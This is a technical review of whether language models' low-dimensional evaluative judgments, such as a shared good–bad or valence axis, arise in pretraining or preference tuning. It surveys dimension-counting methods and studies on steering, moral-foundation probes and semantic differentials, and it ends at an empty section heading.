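# Whether the low-dimensional evaluations of language models come from pretraining or from preference tuning

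## The question and how dimensions are counted

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text. People increasingly use them to judge questions such as whether an act was wrong, what emotion a sentence carries, or which of two policies or answers is better. Several research groups have found that a large part of the variation in these judgments lies along one or a few dimensions, fewer than one would expect, and that the most prominent dimension separates good from bad. An evaluative core is the small set of dimensions, if there is one, that accounts for most of the variation in a model's evaluative judgments.

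Researchers disagree about where such a core comes from. Two stages of training could plausibly produce it. During pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of human writing, which is full of praise and blame. During preference tuning, the developer adjusts the model to fit people's choices between answers, usually by turning those choices into a single score. The core may also be partly a product of measurement, because the number of dimensions in a dataset depends on the formula and the items used. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) reported one shared dimension for "good" and "true" (the Valence-Assent Axis) in eight instruction-tuned models. They called its origin an open question but guessed that it comes from pretraining.

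### From base model to tuned model

In pretraining, a developer feeds text to the network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

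Tuning usually begins with instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer keeps the next-token objective and changes the data to example prompts with good answers. Preference tuning follows, and its data are comparisons: a person, or another AI model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number r. In the standard form, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

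P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training the reward model raises r for winning answers and lowers it for losing ones. The language model then generates answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make answers with high r more likely. This step maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the starting model.

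Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still gives each answer an implicit score, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model.

Either way, each answer gets one number. A statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the procedure as inferring a latent reward function from noisy and possibly heterogeneous preferences. One annotator may favour tact and another bluntness, but both sets of choices go into the same scale. This is why preference tuning is suspected of compressing values. The single number doesn't establish that it does, because one number can reflect several considerations, just as an examiner's mark can depend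 on accuracy, style and length.

The obvious test is to compare a base model with its tuned version, but the two often differ by more than preference tuning. Many developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct or software passes a test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that RLHF in production is rarely a single pass, since developers keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. Lambert counts the use of high-quality data near the end of pretraining as a post-training technique, so by that definition a released "base" model may already have had some post-training.

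To attribute a change to one training stage, a researcher needs the model from before and after that stage. Developers publish only the final version of many models, and for some, such as Qwen 3 32B, they have released no base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) released training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage.

### Directions and principal components

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers in the smallest version and 4,608 in the largest. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction in this space assigns a weight to each number, and multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding the results gives the text's position along the direction. If texts about pleasant things land at one end and texts about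 unpleasant things at the other, the direction carries valence, which is how good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, the model represents something as being. To test whether a direction influences what the model writes, researchers can add it to the activations while the model runs, a technique called steering.

Principal component analysis finds such directions without anyone specifying them beforehand. For example, Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, started from 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions. Hollowell averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all stories and removed the directions that dominate neutral dialogue. This gave one vector per emotion, or 171 points. The analysis centres these points and finds the direction along which they spread most, called the first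 principal component (PC1). PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to PC1, and so on until no spread is left. Each component's eigenvalue is the variance of the points along it.

Researchers label each component after this procedure by looking at what lies at its two ends. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that PC1 in the base version of the largest Gemma 2 ran from optimistic, kind and cheerful at one end to terrified, hysterical and frightened at the other. A stricter check compares positions along the component with human ratings. Across six Gemma 2 models, base and tuned, Hollowell found correlations of .71 to .78 between PC1 and people's ratings of valence.

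The result depends on the choice of items as well as on the model. Lu and colleagues picked their value statements so that the model supported about half and opposed the rest. If it had supported nearly all of them, the difference between support and opposition would have contributed little variance, and PC1 might have tracked topic or wording instead.

### Three counts and why they disagree

Once the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are known, there are several ways to state how many dimensions the data have. The simplest is the variance share of PC1, λ₁ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. A second count is the number of components needed to reach some fraction of the variance, often 90%. The threshold is a matter of convention, and *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) recommends the participation ratio as a way to avoid choosing one:

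participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 1 if one component holds all the variance, and k if k components share it equally. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call it a soft count because a tiny extra eigenvalue raises it only slightly, whereas a count of nonzero eigenvalues would rise by one.

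If five components have eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the eigenvalues sum to 8 and PC1 holds 50% of the variance. The first four components hold 87.5%, so reaching 90% takes all five. The participation ratio is 64 / (16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 64 / 20 = 3.2. A paper could therefore correctly report either that one dimension explains half of the variance or that all five are needed to explain 90% of it.

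Several of the studies on language models use another measure, the effective rank. It is the exponential of the entropy of the components' shares of the variance, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each component's share. For the five eigenvalues above, it is 4. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a re-examination of claims that language models all give similar answers, warns that effective rank and participation ratio can diverge when many small eigenvalues follow the large ones. The second row of the table shows how large the difference can be.

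| Eigenvalues | PC1 share | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 3.2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10, then one hundred of 0.1 | 50% | 4.0 | 20 | 81 |

The number of dimensions also depends on the formula in real data, so a claim of "fewer dimensions" is incomplete unless it names the formula. For Hollowell's 171 emotion vectors, PC1 explained 27% to 32% of the variance, depending on the model, and the participation ratio ranged from 6.9 to 8.4. TwoNN, which uses each point's two nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the cloud fills locally, gave about 4.3 for the same vectors. The measures also changed differently with model size. From the smallest base model to the largest, the PC1 share fell by almost five percentage points and the participation ratio rose from 6.9 to 8.4, while the TwoNN estimate and the correlation of PC1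 with valence hardly changed.

Small samples lower the measured participation ratio. Chun and colleagues derived an approximation in which one over the measured ratio is about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of recorded units and γ is the true ratio. Suppose the true ratio is 100 for a base model and 50 for its tuned version. If a researcher tests both on 50 items in a layer with 4,096 units, the measured ratios will be about 33 and 25, so a halving looks like a drop of a quarter. *BenchScope* (2026), which applies the ratio to AI benchmarks, points out that it can never exceed the number of rows or the number of columns in the data, whichever is smaller, so a three-question test can show at most three dimensions.

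A component that explains a large share of the variance also isn't necessarily important for what the model can do. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, kept only the ten largest components of the representations in OLMo-2 7B, and its accuracy on a science quiz fell from 97% to under 16%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy stayed at nearly 97%. A good–bad axis can therefore be the largest component in a set of judgments even if the model relies on the many smaller components for most of the distinctions it makes.

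### Four things that can be low-dimensional

All of these formulas work on a table of numbers. The meaning of a low count depends on what the rows and columns represent, and studies of "compressed values" have used at least four kinds of table.

| What has few dimensions | Rows | Columns | What a low count means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representations inside one model | Texts or concepts | Activations | Few independent distinctions account for most of the variance among the texts |
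| One model's judgments | Cases, or people the model answers as | Questions | The answer to one question goes far toward predicting the others |
| Differences between models | Models | Questions or tests | Models differ from each other in few independent ways |
| Sampled answers | Repeated answers to one prompt | Numbers encoding each answer's content | The answers vary in few ways |

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) is a clear example of the judgment kind. Suchecki and Florès described 14,000 respondents of the European Social Survey to two tuned models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each respondent. The real respondents' answers had a participation ratio of 9.67 out of a possible 15, compared with 5.03 for Gemini's answers and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini's.

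Gemini's answers had 87% as much variance as the human ones and GPT-5-mini's only 62%, although GPT-5-mini had a slightly higher dimension count. On six of the questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's did, but its answers were correlated across questions. Suchecki and Florès suggest that both models rely on the same few value statements in the persona for many different questions, which would produce such correlations. If so, part of the low dimension count comes from the task of playing a described person. The study included no base models, so it cannot show what tuning contributed.

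Dimension counts over sampled answers also need care, because nearly identical answers could get a high count if they differed in many tiny, unrelated ways. Both measures in the re-examination of the Artificial Hivemind claims use centred data, so they describe the shape of the spread and leave out the average answer.

The four can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical model might always take the same side on each of ten unrelated issues, such as nuclear power, school uniforms and zoos. Its answers would show no variety of opinion, however often they were sampled, but it could still represent each issue internally along a separate direction. If the ten vectors were of equal length and at right angles, their participation ratio after centring would be 9, the maximum for ten points.

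The fixed positions are the model's default stance, which it takes when the prompt asks for no particular perspective. Its steerability, or how well it adopts a perspective on request, is separate. If asked to answer as a variety of people, the model might shift its position on each issue independently, and then its judgments would also have many dimensions. If a second model takes the opposite side on all ten issues, the two models differ along a single line, but this is true of any two models that differ, so we can't tell from it how many issues either one represents.

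Conversely, a model can produce varied output from one dimension. For example, it could select an overall level of approval at random before each answer and apply it to everything it evaluates.

### Three views and what they predict

On the pretraining view, a model learns the evaluative core from human writing, and tuning at most changes how the model uses it. The base model should already have a leading component that separates good from bad, and its variance share and participation ratio should be close to those of the tuned model on the same inputs. Tuning could still change the model's default stances and make its answers less varied without contradicting this view.

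The replication on base Gemma 2 27B fits the expected pattern. The first principal component held 26.7% of the variance among emotion vectors, against about 27% in the original study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tuned model. This agreement is only suggestive, because neither model was trained from the other. Lambert gives a more general reason to expect such results. In what he calls the elicitation interpretation, tuning draws out and amplifies what the base model already contains. He thinks this probably holds only for lighter tuning, because developers of frontier models now use far more computation in the later stages of training.

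The preference-tuning view holds that fitting a model to a single score produces the core or makes it dominant. If so, the base model should have a higher participation ratio, or a first component that has little to do with good and bad. The tuned model should have a lower ratio and a larger share of the variance on PC1. This change should appear after RLHF or DPO, and be absent or much smaller after instruction tuning alone. It should also be larger when the penalty β is weaker.

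*The Value Axis* (2026) reports the kind of comparison this view needs, though for post-training as a whole rather than preference tuning alone. It scored 57,432 user prompts along one internal direction in Qwen3-8B and in the corresponding base model. In the post-trained model, 33% of the highest-scoring quarter of prompts asked for information extraction, against 0% of the lowest-scoring quarter. The base model showed no such trend, and the paper concludes that post-training introduced it. However, the base model could represent the same distinction along a different direction, which this comparison would miss.

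Both views can be partly right. A good–bad direction could come from pretraining and take up a growing share of the variance during preference tuning. The base model would then have the same direction as its tuned version, but its eigenvalue would be smaller relative to the others.

One view is that models hold several partly independent evaluative distinctions, with no single core, and that these look like one because of the choice of items, formula and sample size. If so, the leading component in both base and tuned models should change when the items change from emotions to policies to factual claims. Changing the item set or the formula should also shift the dimension count at least as much as tuning does. It would count against this view if a direction found from one set of judgments predicted judgments in unrelated domains, and controlled them when used for steering, in both base and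 tuned models.

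## Whether models evaluate along one dimension or several

The question of which training stage produces an evaluative core arises only if language models have one. The strongest evidence that they do is the Valence-Assent Axis, a shared dimension for "good" and "true" that Lu and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models. But work on moral concepts in base models suggests several distinct directions that only partly overlap.

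### One axis for support, valence and truth

Lu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a tuned 48-layer model from Alibaba. They gave it 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked for its opinion in two formats. In the binary format, the model answered A to support a statement or B to oppose it. In the rating format, it gave a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They then ran a principal component analysis at every layer on the activations for 134 of the statements, balanced between support and opposition.

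The first principal components of the two formats were most alike at layer 28, with a correlation of .761, so Lu and colleagues took their axis from the binary format at that layer. The axis explained 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's position along it correlated .892 with the model's decision. No other component correlated with the decision above .3. The second component seemed to track how strongly the model judged, regardless of which way it decided.

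Part of this result follows from the task. A model that must answer A or B needs activations that differ between the two answers, so some direction must predict the answer. It's less obvious that this direction should also be the largest component, because the statements also differed in topic and wording. Even so, almost three quarters of the variance lay along other components.

Tests of the axis on other tasks are more informative. When Lu and colleagues steered the model along it toward "support" while the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, the classifications became more positive. They also asked the model to choose between two words after a string of X's, with no other context. Steering strongly affected the choice in 80 pairs of one good and one bad word (a regression slope of 0.80), but had no statistically detectable effect in 20 neutral pairs, such as "banana"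 and "apple" (a slope of 0.03).

A separate PC1 came from asking whether statements about alphabetical order, such as "a" coming before "b", were right or wrong. The statements' positions along this truth axis correlated .995 with their positions along the original axis. For an axis derived from classifying single words as positive or negative, the correlation was .964.

Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. When steered away from the correct answer, it often produced a tidy argument from a false premise. For example, it claimed that "i" comes before "h" to justify placing "ice" before "house". Lu and colleagues replicated the steering effects on value statements and headlines in all eight models, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from four families.

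### How close the axes are

The correlations of .964 and .995 compare positions along two directions, but the directions themselves are much less alike. In their supplement, Lu and colleagues report that the original axis correlates .556 with the word-valence axis and .640 with the truth axis. Such a correlation is roughly the cosine of the angle between two directions, so .556 means that they are about 56 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the overlap is large, but the directions are far from identical.

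Both sets of numbers can be right because of how the items spread. Let c be the cosine between the two axes. The valence axis is PC1 of the word task, so the words vary most along it; call that variance λ. The original axis consists of a part along the valence axis and a part at right angles to it, and w is the words' variance along the latter. The correlation between the two sets of positions is then

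r = c / √(c² + (1 − c²) · w/λ).

If c is .556 and λ is thirty times w, r is .96. Any direction with a sizable component along the valence axis will rank these words in almost the same order, whatever its other components. The table shows the same gap in every model that Lu and colleagues tested.

| Model (all tuned) | Word valence: positions | Word valence: directions | Alphabet facts: positions | Alphabet facts: directions |
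|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | .991 | .617 | .999 | .804 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | .873 | .327 | .947 | .521 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .992 | .684 | .989 | .660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .985 | .555 | .741 | .382 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .993 | .677 | .950 | .511 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | .964 | .556 | .995 | .640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | .861 | .473 | .994 | .526 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .950 | .595 | .988 | .606 |

"Truth" is also an imprecise name for what the second pair of columns measures. In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than the facts. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got only 51% of the alphabet questions right, about what guessing would achieve. Positions along the axis perfectly separated the statements it called right from those it called wrong, but they separated true statements from false ones much less well (an AUC of .71, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This fits the word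 "assent" in the axis's name, and Lu and colleagues interpret the axis in smaller models as reflecting internal confidence more than correctness.

### Whether the axis is a yes/no signal

Lu and colleagues took the axis, PC1, from the moment before the model answers a question about support or opposition, with the two answers in balance. PC1 might therefore be, at least in part, a general signal for answering yes rather than an evaluation.

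The axis must do more than raise the probability of the letter A, because it resembles one derived from ratings between 0 and 9. Steering also worked in the headline task, where the answers were either the letters M and N or numbers. When Lu and colleagues instead asked the model to evaluate claims such as "Aliens have visited Earth" in its own words, steering shifted both its arguments and its one-sentence conclusion from opposition to support.

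A more abstract yes/no signal would persist through all of these changes, because "support", "positive" and "right" are each the affirmative answer to their question. The best evidence against such a signal comes from the prompt that asks the model to choose between two words. That prompt contains no proposal to agree with, and the model still moved toward the better word. But some of the pairs, such as "correct" and "incorrect", are also words for agreeing and disagreeing.

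Reversing the question would be a stricter control, and *The Value Axis* does this for the direction it studies in Qwen3-8B, which tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. The researchers showed the model its own unfinished solutions to competition maths problems. Steering toward high value made the model say "yes" more often when asked whether the answer would be correct, and less often when asked whether it would be incorrect. If steering had simply promoted the word "yes", it would have become more frequent in both cases. None of Lu and colleagues' prompts reverses the question, so their results only partly separate approval from agreement.

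Asking a model for an answer can change the direction that researchers find. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared the directions that separate true from false statements with and without the question "Is the following correct?" When only the question was added, the direction stayed close to the one from the bare statements, but it changed when the prompt also ended with an "Answer" cue. Whether the prompt ended in a colon or a period made almost no difference. A direction measured just before an answer may therefore differ from the one a model uses when it only reads an opinion.

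This makes it hard to extend the result to base models, which don't answer questions reliably, and Lu and colleagues tested none. They guess that the axis comes from pretraining because truth, value and agreement are linked in human language, and they add that RLHF may refine it. The eight replications show that the axis is common among tuned models, but not whether it comes from pretraining.

### Six moral directions in base models

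In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied base models without asking them questions. The study drew on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that human moral judgment draws on several innate concerns. It used a version with six foundations, each paired with its violation: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, and each pair matched a sentence with moral content to a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

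Reblitz-Richardson ran the sentences through OLMo-2 1B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Reblitz-Richardson then fitted a linear probe for each of the six foundations at every layer. Each probe is a direction fitted to separate the moral sentences from their neutral partners, and the angles between the six directions indicate how the model organises moral content. The cosines between them would be near 1 if the model had only a general detector for morality, and near 0 if the foundations had nothing in common.

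The mean cosine at layer 7 was .26, and the fifteen values ranged from .19 (care and authority) to .33 (loyalty and authority). To test whether any six concepts would give this result, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was .013. The results were similar in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, and in OLMoE, which has a different architecture.

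The overlap depends heavily on the neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six sets of non-moral sentences with one shared pool of neutral ones, the mean cosine between the probes rose to .53, twice the figure for the moral probes. With a shared pool, all six probes detect whatever distinguishes that pool. A study that uses one neutral baseline for many concepts can therefore find a large common dimension unrelated to how the model evaluates. The moral probes avoid this problem because each moral sentence has its own neutral partner.

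The choice of sentences affected the directions more than the choice of foundation did. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis in OLMo-2 7B with 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and validated. The six new directions again had positive cosines with one another, but each had a cosine of only .07 to .21 with the direction for the same foundation in the first dataset. By the same method, the directions for different foundations within the first dataset had a mean cosine of .41. Some of this gap arises because the new directions are noisy, with only five scenarios per foundation. Still, the gap makes it risky to treat any one direction as the model's representation of care or loyalty.

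### What a count of five rules out

Reblitz-Richardson also counted how many principal components are needed to explain 90% of the variance in the six directions, and found five in every layer of all three models. Five is the maximum possible, because the analysis first subtracts the average of the six directions, and six points around their own average can span at most five dimensions. The probes also gave a count of five at step 0 of training, when the network's weights were still random, so the result is not strong evidence for many dimensions.

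Subtracting the average also removes what the six directions have in common, so the count leaves it out. The table shows this for six idealised directions with the same cosine between every pair.

| Cosine of each pair | PC1 share without subtracting the average | Participation ratio without subtracting the average | Components for 90% after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 6.0 | 5 |
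| .26 | 38% | 4.5 | 5 |
| .90 | 92% | 1.2 | 5 |

The low cosines rule out a collapse into a single moral detector. Reblitz-Richardson draws this conclusion from the count, but the bottom row shows that almost identical directions also give a count of five. The count does exclude simpler arrangements of the differences between foundations. For example, the theory groups care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding communities. If each group had a single direction, the count would be one. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping, although a test with only six foundations couldn't have detected a weak version of it.

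The cosines are also more informative about training. The Allen Institute for AI has released 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining, and Reblitz-Richardson measured the six directions in each.

| Pretraining step | Mean cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | .18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | .31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | .34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | .29 | 96–98% |

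The common part forms within a few thousand steps, before the probes reach full accuracy. It then shrinks slowly as the foundations become more distinct. These models had no preference tuning, so preference tuning can't have produced the common part.

This common part may not be evaluative, because the probes separate moral from neutral sentences rather than good from bad. The six directions may overlap because all the moral sentences are about morality, or because they are more emotional than their neutral partners. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the second possibility and names the missing control, a set of probes for pleasant and unpleasant content with no moral meaning. The non-moral controls include a sentiment probe, but a single probe can't show whether the directions for several emotional topics would overlap.

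Moral conflicts add more dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, each setting two moral foundations against each other. In one dilemma, a nurse breaks medication rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, the directions for a dilemma's two foundations accounted for about 12% of its direction, versus about 4% for two unrelated foundations. Using all six foundations accounted for little more than the matching pair did. Much of the remainder may reflect style, because the dilemmas were short narratives while the original sentences were plain statements.

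The moral foundations may be too coarse a unit. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrow features, and found that each foundation consists of several of these features, such as one for emotional distress. The features aligned most strongly with fairness and loyalty in a base Llama model, and with care and sanctity in the instruction-tuned version. Tuning might therefore change which moral concerns are prominent without changing how many distinctions the model makes.

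### Moral value in judgments of grammar and price

If a model had one general sense of "good", it should rate a sentence about a cruel act as worse in every respect, including grammar. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this on about 30 models in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with an increasing number of grammatical errors. A second set of 68 sentences placed cheap or expensive objects in the same 17 scenes, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. People's ratings of morality and grammaticality were nearly independent, with a correlation of only .05.

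Many models did not keep moral ratings separate from grammatical or economic ones. Moral and grammatical ratings correlated significantly in 11 models, including Gemma 3 27B (.40) and Qwen2.5 72B (.39). On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children an average of −3.77 for grammar, while a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water got 9.29. Moral and economic ratings correlated significantly in 19 models, including Qwen2.5 7B (.73). Neither correlation was significant in larger closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

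Moral content influenced Gemma 3 27B's grammar ratings, but grammar had little influence on its moral ratings. The model's moral ratings correlated .98 with people's moral ratings and almost not at all with their grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated .80 with people's grammar ratings, but also .40 with their moral ratings. A single general dimension would have distorted both kinds of rating. These models therefore have an accurate moral scale and other scales that moral content distorts.

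Pleasantness explains only part of the moral scenes' effect. Cho and colleagues replaced these scenes with morally neutral ones that were pleasant or disgusting, such as a hot bath or a rotting rat. In the 11 models with the grammar effect, the average correlation fell from .37 to .18, and only one model's correlation remained significant. For prices, however, pleasantness had a significant effect in 8 of the 19 models. Moral goodness and pleasantness are therefore at least partly separate, even where they influence the same rating.

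To see whether moral information causes the errors, Cho and colleagues altered the activations of three models while the models gave ratings. They found a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for harmful acts from the average for virtuous ones. The usual way to remove a direction v from an activation vector x is to subtract x's component along v, giving x − (x·v)v. This did not reliably change the models' moral ratings, so the researchers subtracted twice the component, which reverses the moral signal. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from .20 to .55 at the most responsive layer. The model's grammar ratings also came closer to people's, and its ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, did not change. The other two models improved similarly.

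Moral information therefore interferes with the model's other judgments, which can improve without it. However, the improvement required doubling the intervention, which reversed the moral direction instead of just removing it. If that direction had contained all the moral information, reversing it should have reversed the bias and made cruel sentences seem more grammatical. The ratings improved instead, so some of the information is probably elsewhere in the activations. Cho and colleagues suggest that models may represent morality redundantly.

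When Cho and colleagues asked models to reason step by step before each rating, the correlation with morality disappeared in all 11 models with the grammar effect and in 15 of the 19 with the price effect. Reasoning would not have this effect in a model that couldn't tell the kinds of value apart. The overlap between them seems to matter most when a model has to give a quick overall rating, as it does in the forced choices of Lu and colleagues' main task.

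Cho and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three models. Because base models are poor at giving ratings, they compared the positions of sentences along the moral, grammatical and economic directions. These positions correlated in both versions of every model, so pretraining alone can produce the overlap. In the middle layers, the correlations were statistically indistinguishable between the two versions of Qwen2.5 7B but differed significantly in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. In Mistral, the correlation between moral and grammatical positions differed by 1.07 between versions, and the correlation between moral and economic positions differed by 1.31. Two correlations can differ by more than 1 only if they have opposite signs, so tuning reversed both relations in those layers.

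### A shared component among distinct directions

A model can evaluate along one dimension and several at once, because each direction can combine a part it shares with the others and a part of its own. If every pair of six directions has a cosine of .26, the average for the moral foundations, each direction has about 38% of its squared length along their average direction and 62% outside it. The shared part is then the largest single component, but there are five other independent dimensions. The axes in Lu and colleagues' study also fit this description, with a larger shared part.

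Whether the common part of a model's evaluations or the differences between them stand out depends on how researchers test the model. Measuring the model as it answers a balanced set of support-or-oppose questions brings out the common part, while probes that compare each concept with its own neutral sentences bring out the differences. The higher cosines in Lu and colleagues' tuned models don't show that tuning enlarged the common part, because those models were about to answer a question and the OLMo models were only processing text.

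A study of where the shared component comes from therefore has to compare a base model with its tuned version on both the size of that component and the number of distinctions the model makes apart from it. Preference tuning could make the component much larger without changing the number of other distinctions.

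## The case that pretraining produces the core

Human writing is full of evaluation, and the evaluations in a text tend to agree. A review that calls a hotel dirty and loud will probably also complain about the breakfast, so a model that keeps track of good and bad will predict the next words better. If evaluation shapes human language this strongly, a model must learn it during pretraining to predict text, and the evaluative core would exist before preference tuning.

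Decades of psychological research support the claim about language. Extending that claim to models is less well supported, because much of the evidence comes from models that had gone through further training after pretraining.

### Why dozens of scales reduce to three

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a method for measuring the associations that words carry. People rate each word on scales between opposite adjectives, such as clean–dirty or large–small. *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the founding studies, in which 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales. Researchers average these ratings across people, then apply factor analysis, a family of methods that includes principal component analysis. Osgood's group arrived at three dimensions, listed here in order of variance explained: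 evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

The ratings reduce to so few dimensions because the scales overlap. People tend to rate kind things as soft and strong things as large. Suppose that 12 of 28 scales correlate .5 with one another and the other 16 don't correlate with any other scale. If each scale has a variance of 1, the first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 11 × .5 = 6.5, which is 23% of the total variance. With no correlations at all, each component would account for 3.6%.

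*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) explains that emotion researchers use almost the same three dimensions but call them valence, dominance and arousal. Evaluation corresponds to valence, which Hollowell found along PC1 in both base and tuned Gemma 2 models.

Dodds and colleagues dispute the choice of axes. Valence and dominance are not independent: they correlated .72 in ratings of nearly 14,000 English words and .49 in a later set of more than 20,000 words and phrases. Dodds and colleagues propose power, danger and structure as the basic dimensions instead. In their account, good–bad is one of several related directions in a plane, alongside weak–powerful, gentle–aggressive and safe–dangerous. Their analysis still supports a small number of dimensions, but it gives good–bad less special status.

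### Word associations inside language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's three dimensions in the embedding table, which stores the vector the model starts from when it processes each token. They note that the dimensions recur across many countries and cultural groups, which suggests that they are a general feature of human language. They compared the embeddings with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, keeping the 301 words that were single tokens and 28 of the survey's 40 scales.

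To build an axis such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of antonyms with roughly that meaning, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the results:

axis = (1/10) Σ (positive word − negative word) / ‖positive word − negative word‖.

A word's position on a scale is the cosine between the word's vector and the scale's axis. Computing this for every word and scale produced a table of 301 rows and 28 columns, in the same format as the survey averages.

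In three sizes of Gemma 3, positions along the axes correlated between .3 and .7 with people's ratings, depending on the scale. The first three principal components explained 40% to 55% of the variance, compared with 11% for unrelated scales. Good–bad had the largest weight on the first component in all three models. The second component matched people's ratings less well. In those ratings it ran from words like "lazy" and "soft" to words like "sword" and "army", which suggests potency. In Gemma it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", and the researchers called it vibrancy. The third component roughly matched activity.

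The models also reproduced the relationships between scales. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scales in Gemma 3 12B, and these values correlated .82 with the corresponding ones in the survey. The axes also overlapped, many with cosines between .1 and .3, and the cosines correlated .76 with the survey correlations. When the researchers applied a transformation that reduces this overlap, the match between word positions and human ratings fell by about a fifth. The overlap therefore reflects how people associate these qualities, and isn't just interference from fitting many directions into a limited space.

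In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied hidden-layer activations instead of the embedding table. They gave Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B four short prompts about each of the 360 words, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. This time they used 32 scales, and three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the words' positions. When they analysed the 32 axes directly, three components explained over 45% of the variance in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% for unrelated axes.

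As in Lu and colleagues' results, positions were more alike than directions. The first component again corresponded to evaluation in both people and models. The second and third did not match well individually, but the three components together spanned a similar space.

Kozlowski and Boutyline also found that the overlap affects output. They asked the models which of two opposite adjectives they associated more with a word, and steered the activations only at that word. Steering a word along one scale also changed its rating on other scales, and the effect grew with the cosine between the two axes. For example, steering "piano" toward beautiful would tend to make the model call it soft. These side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

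### What tuned models reveal about pretraining

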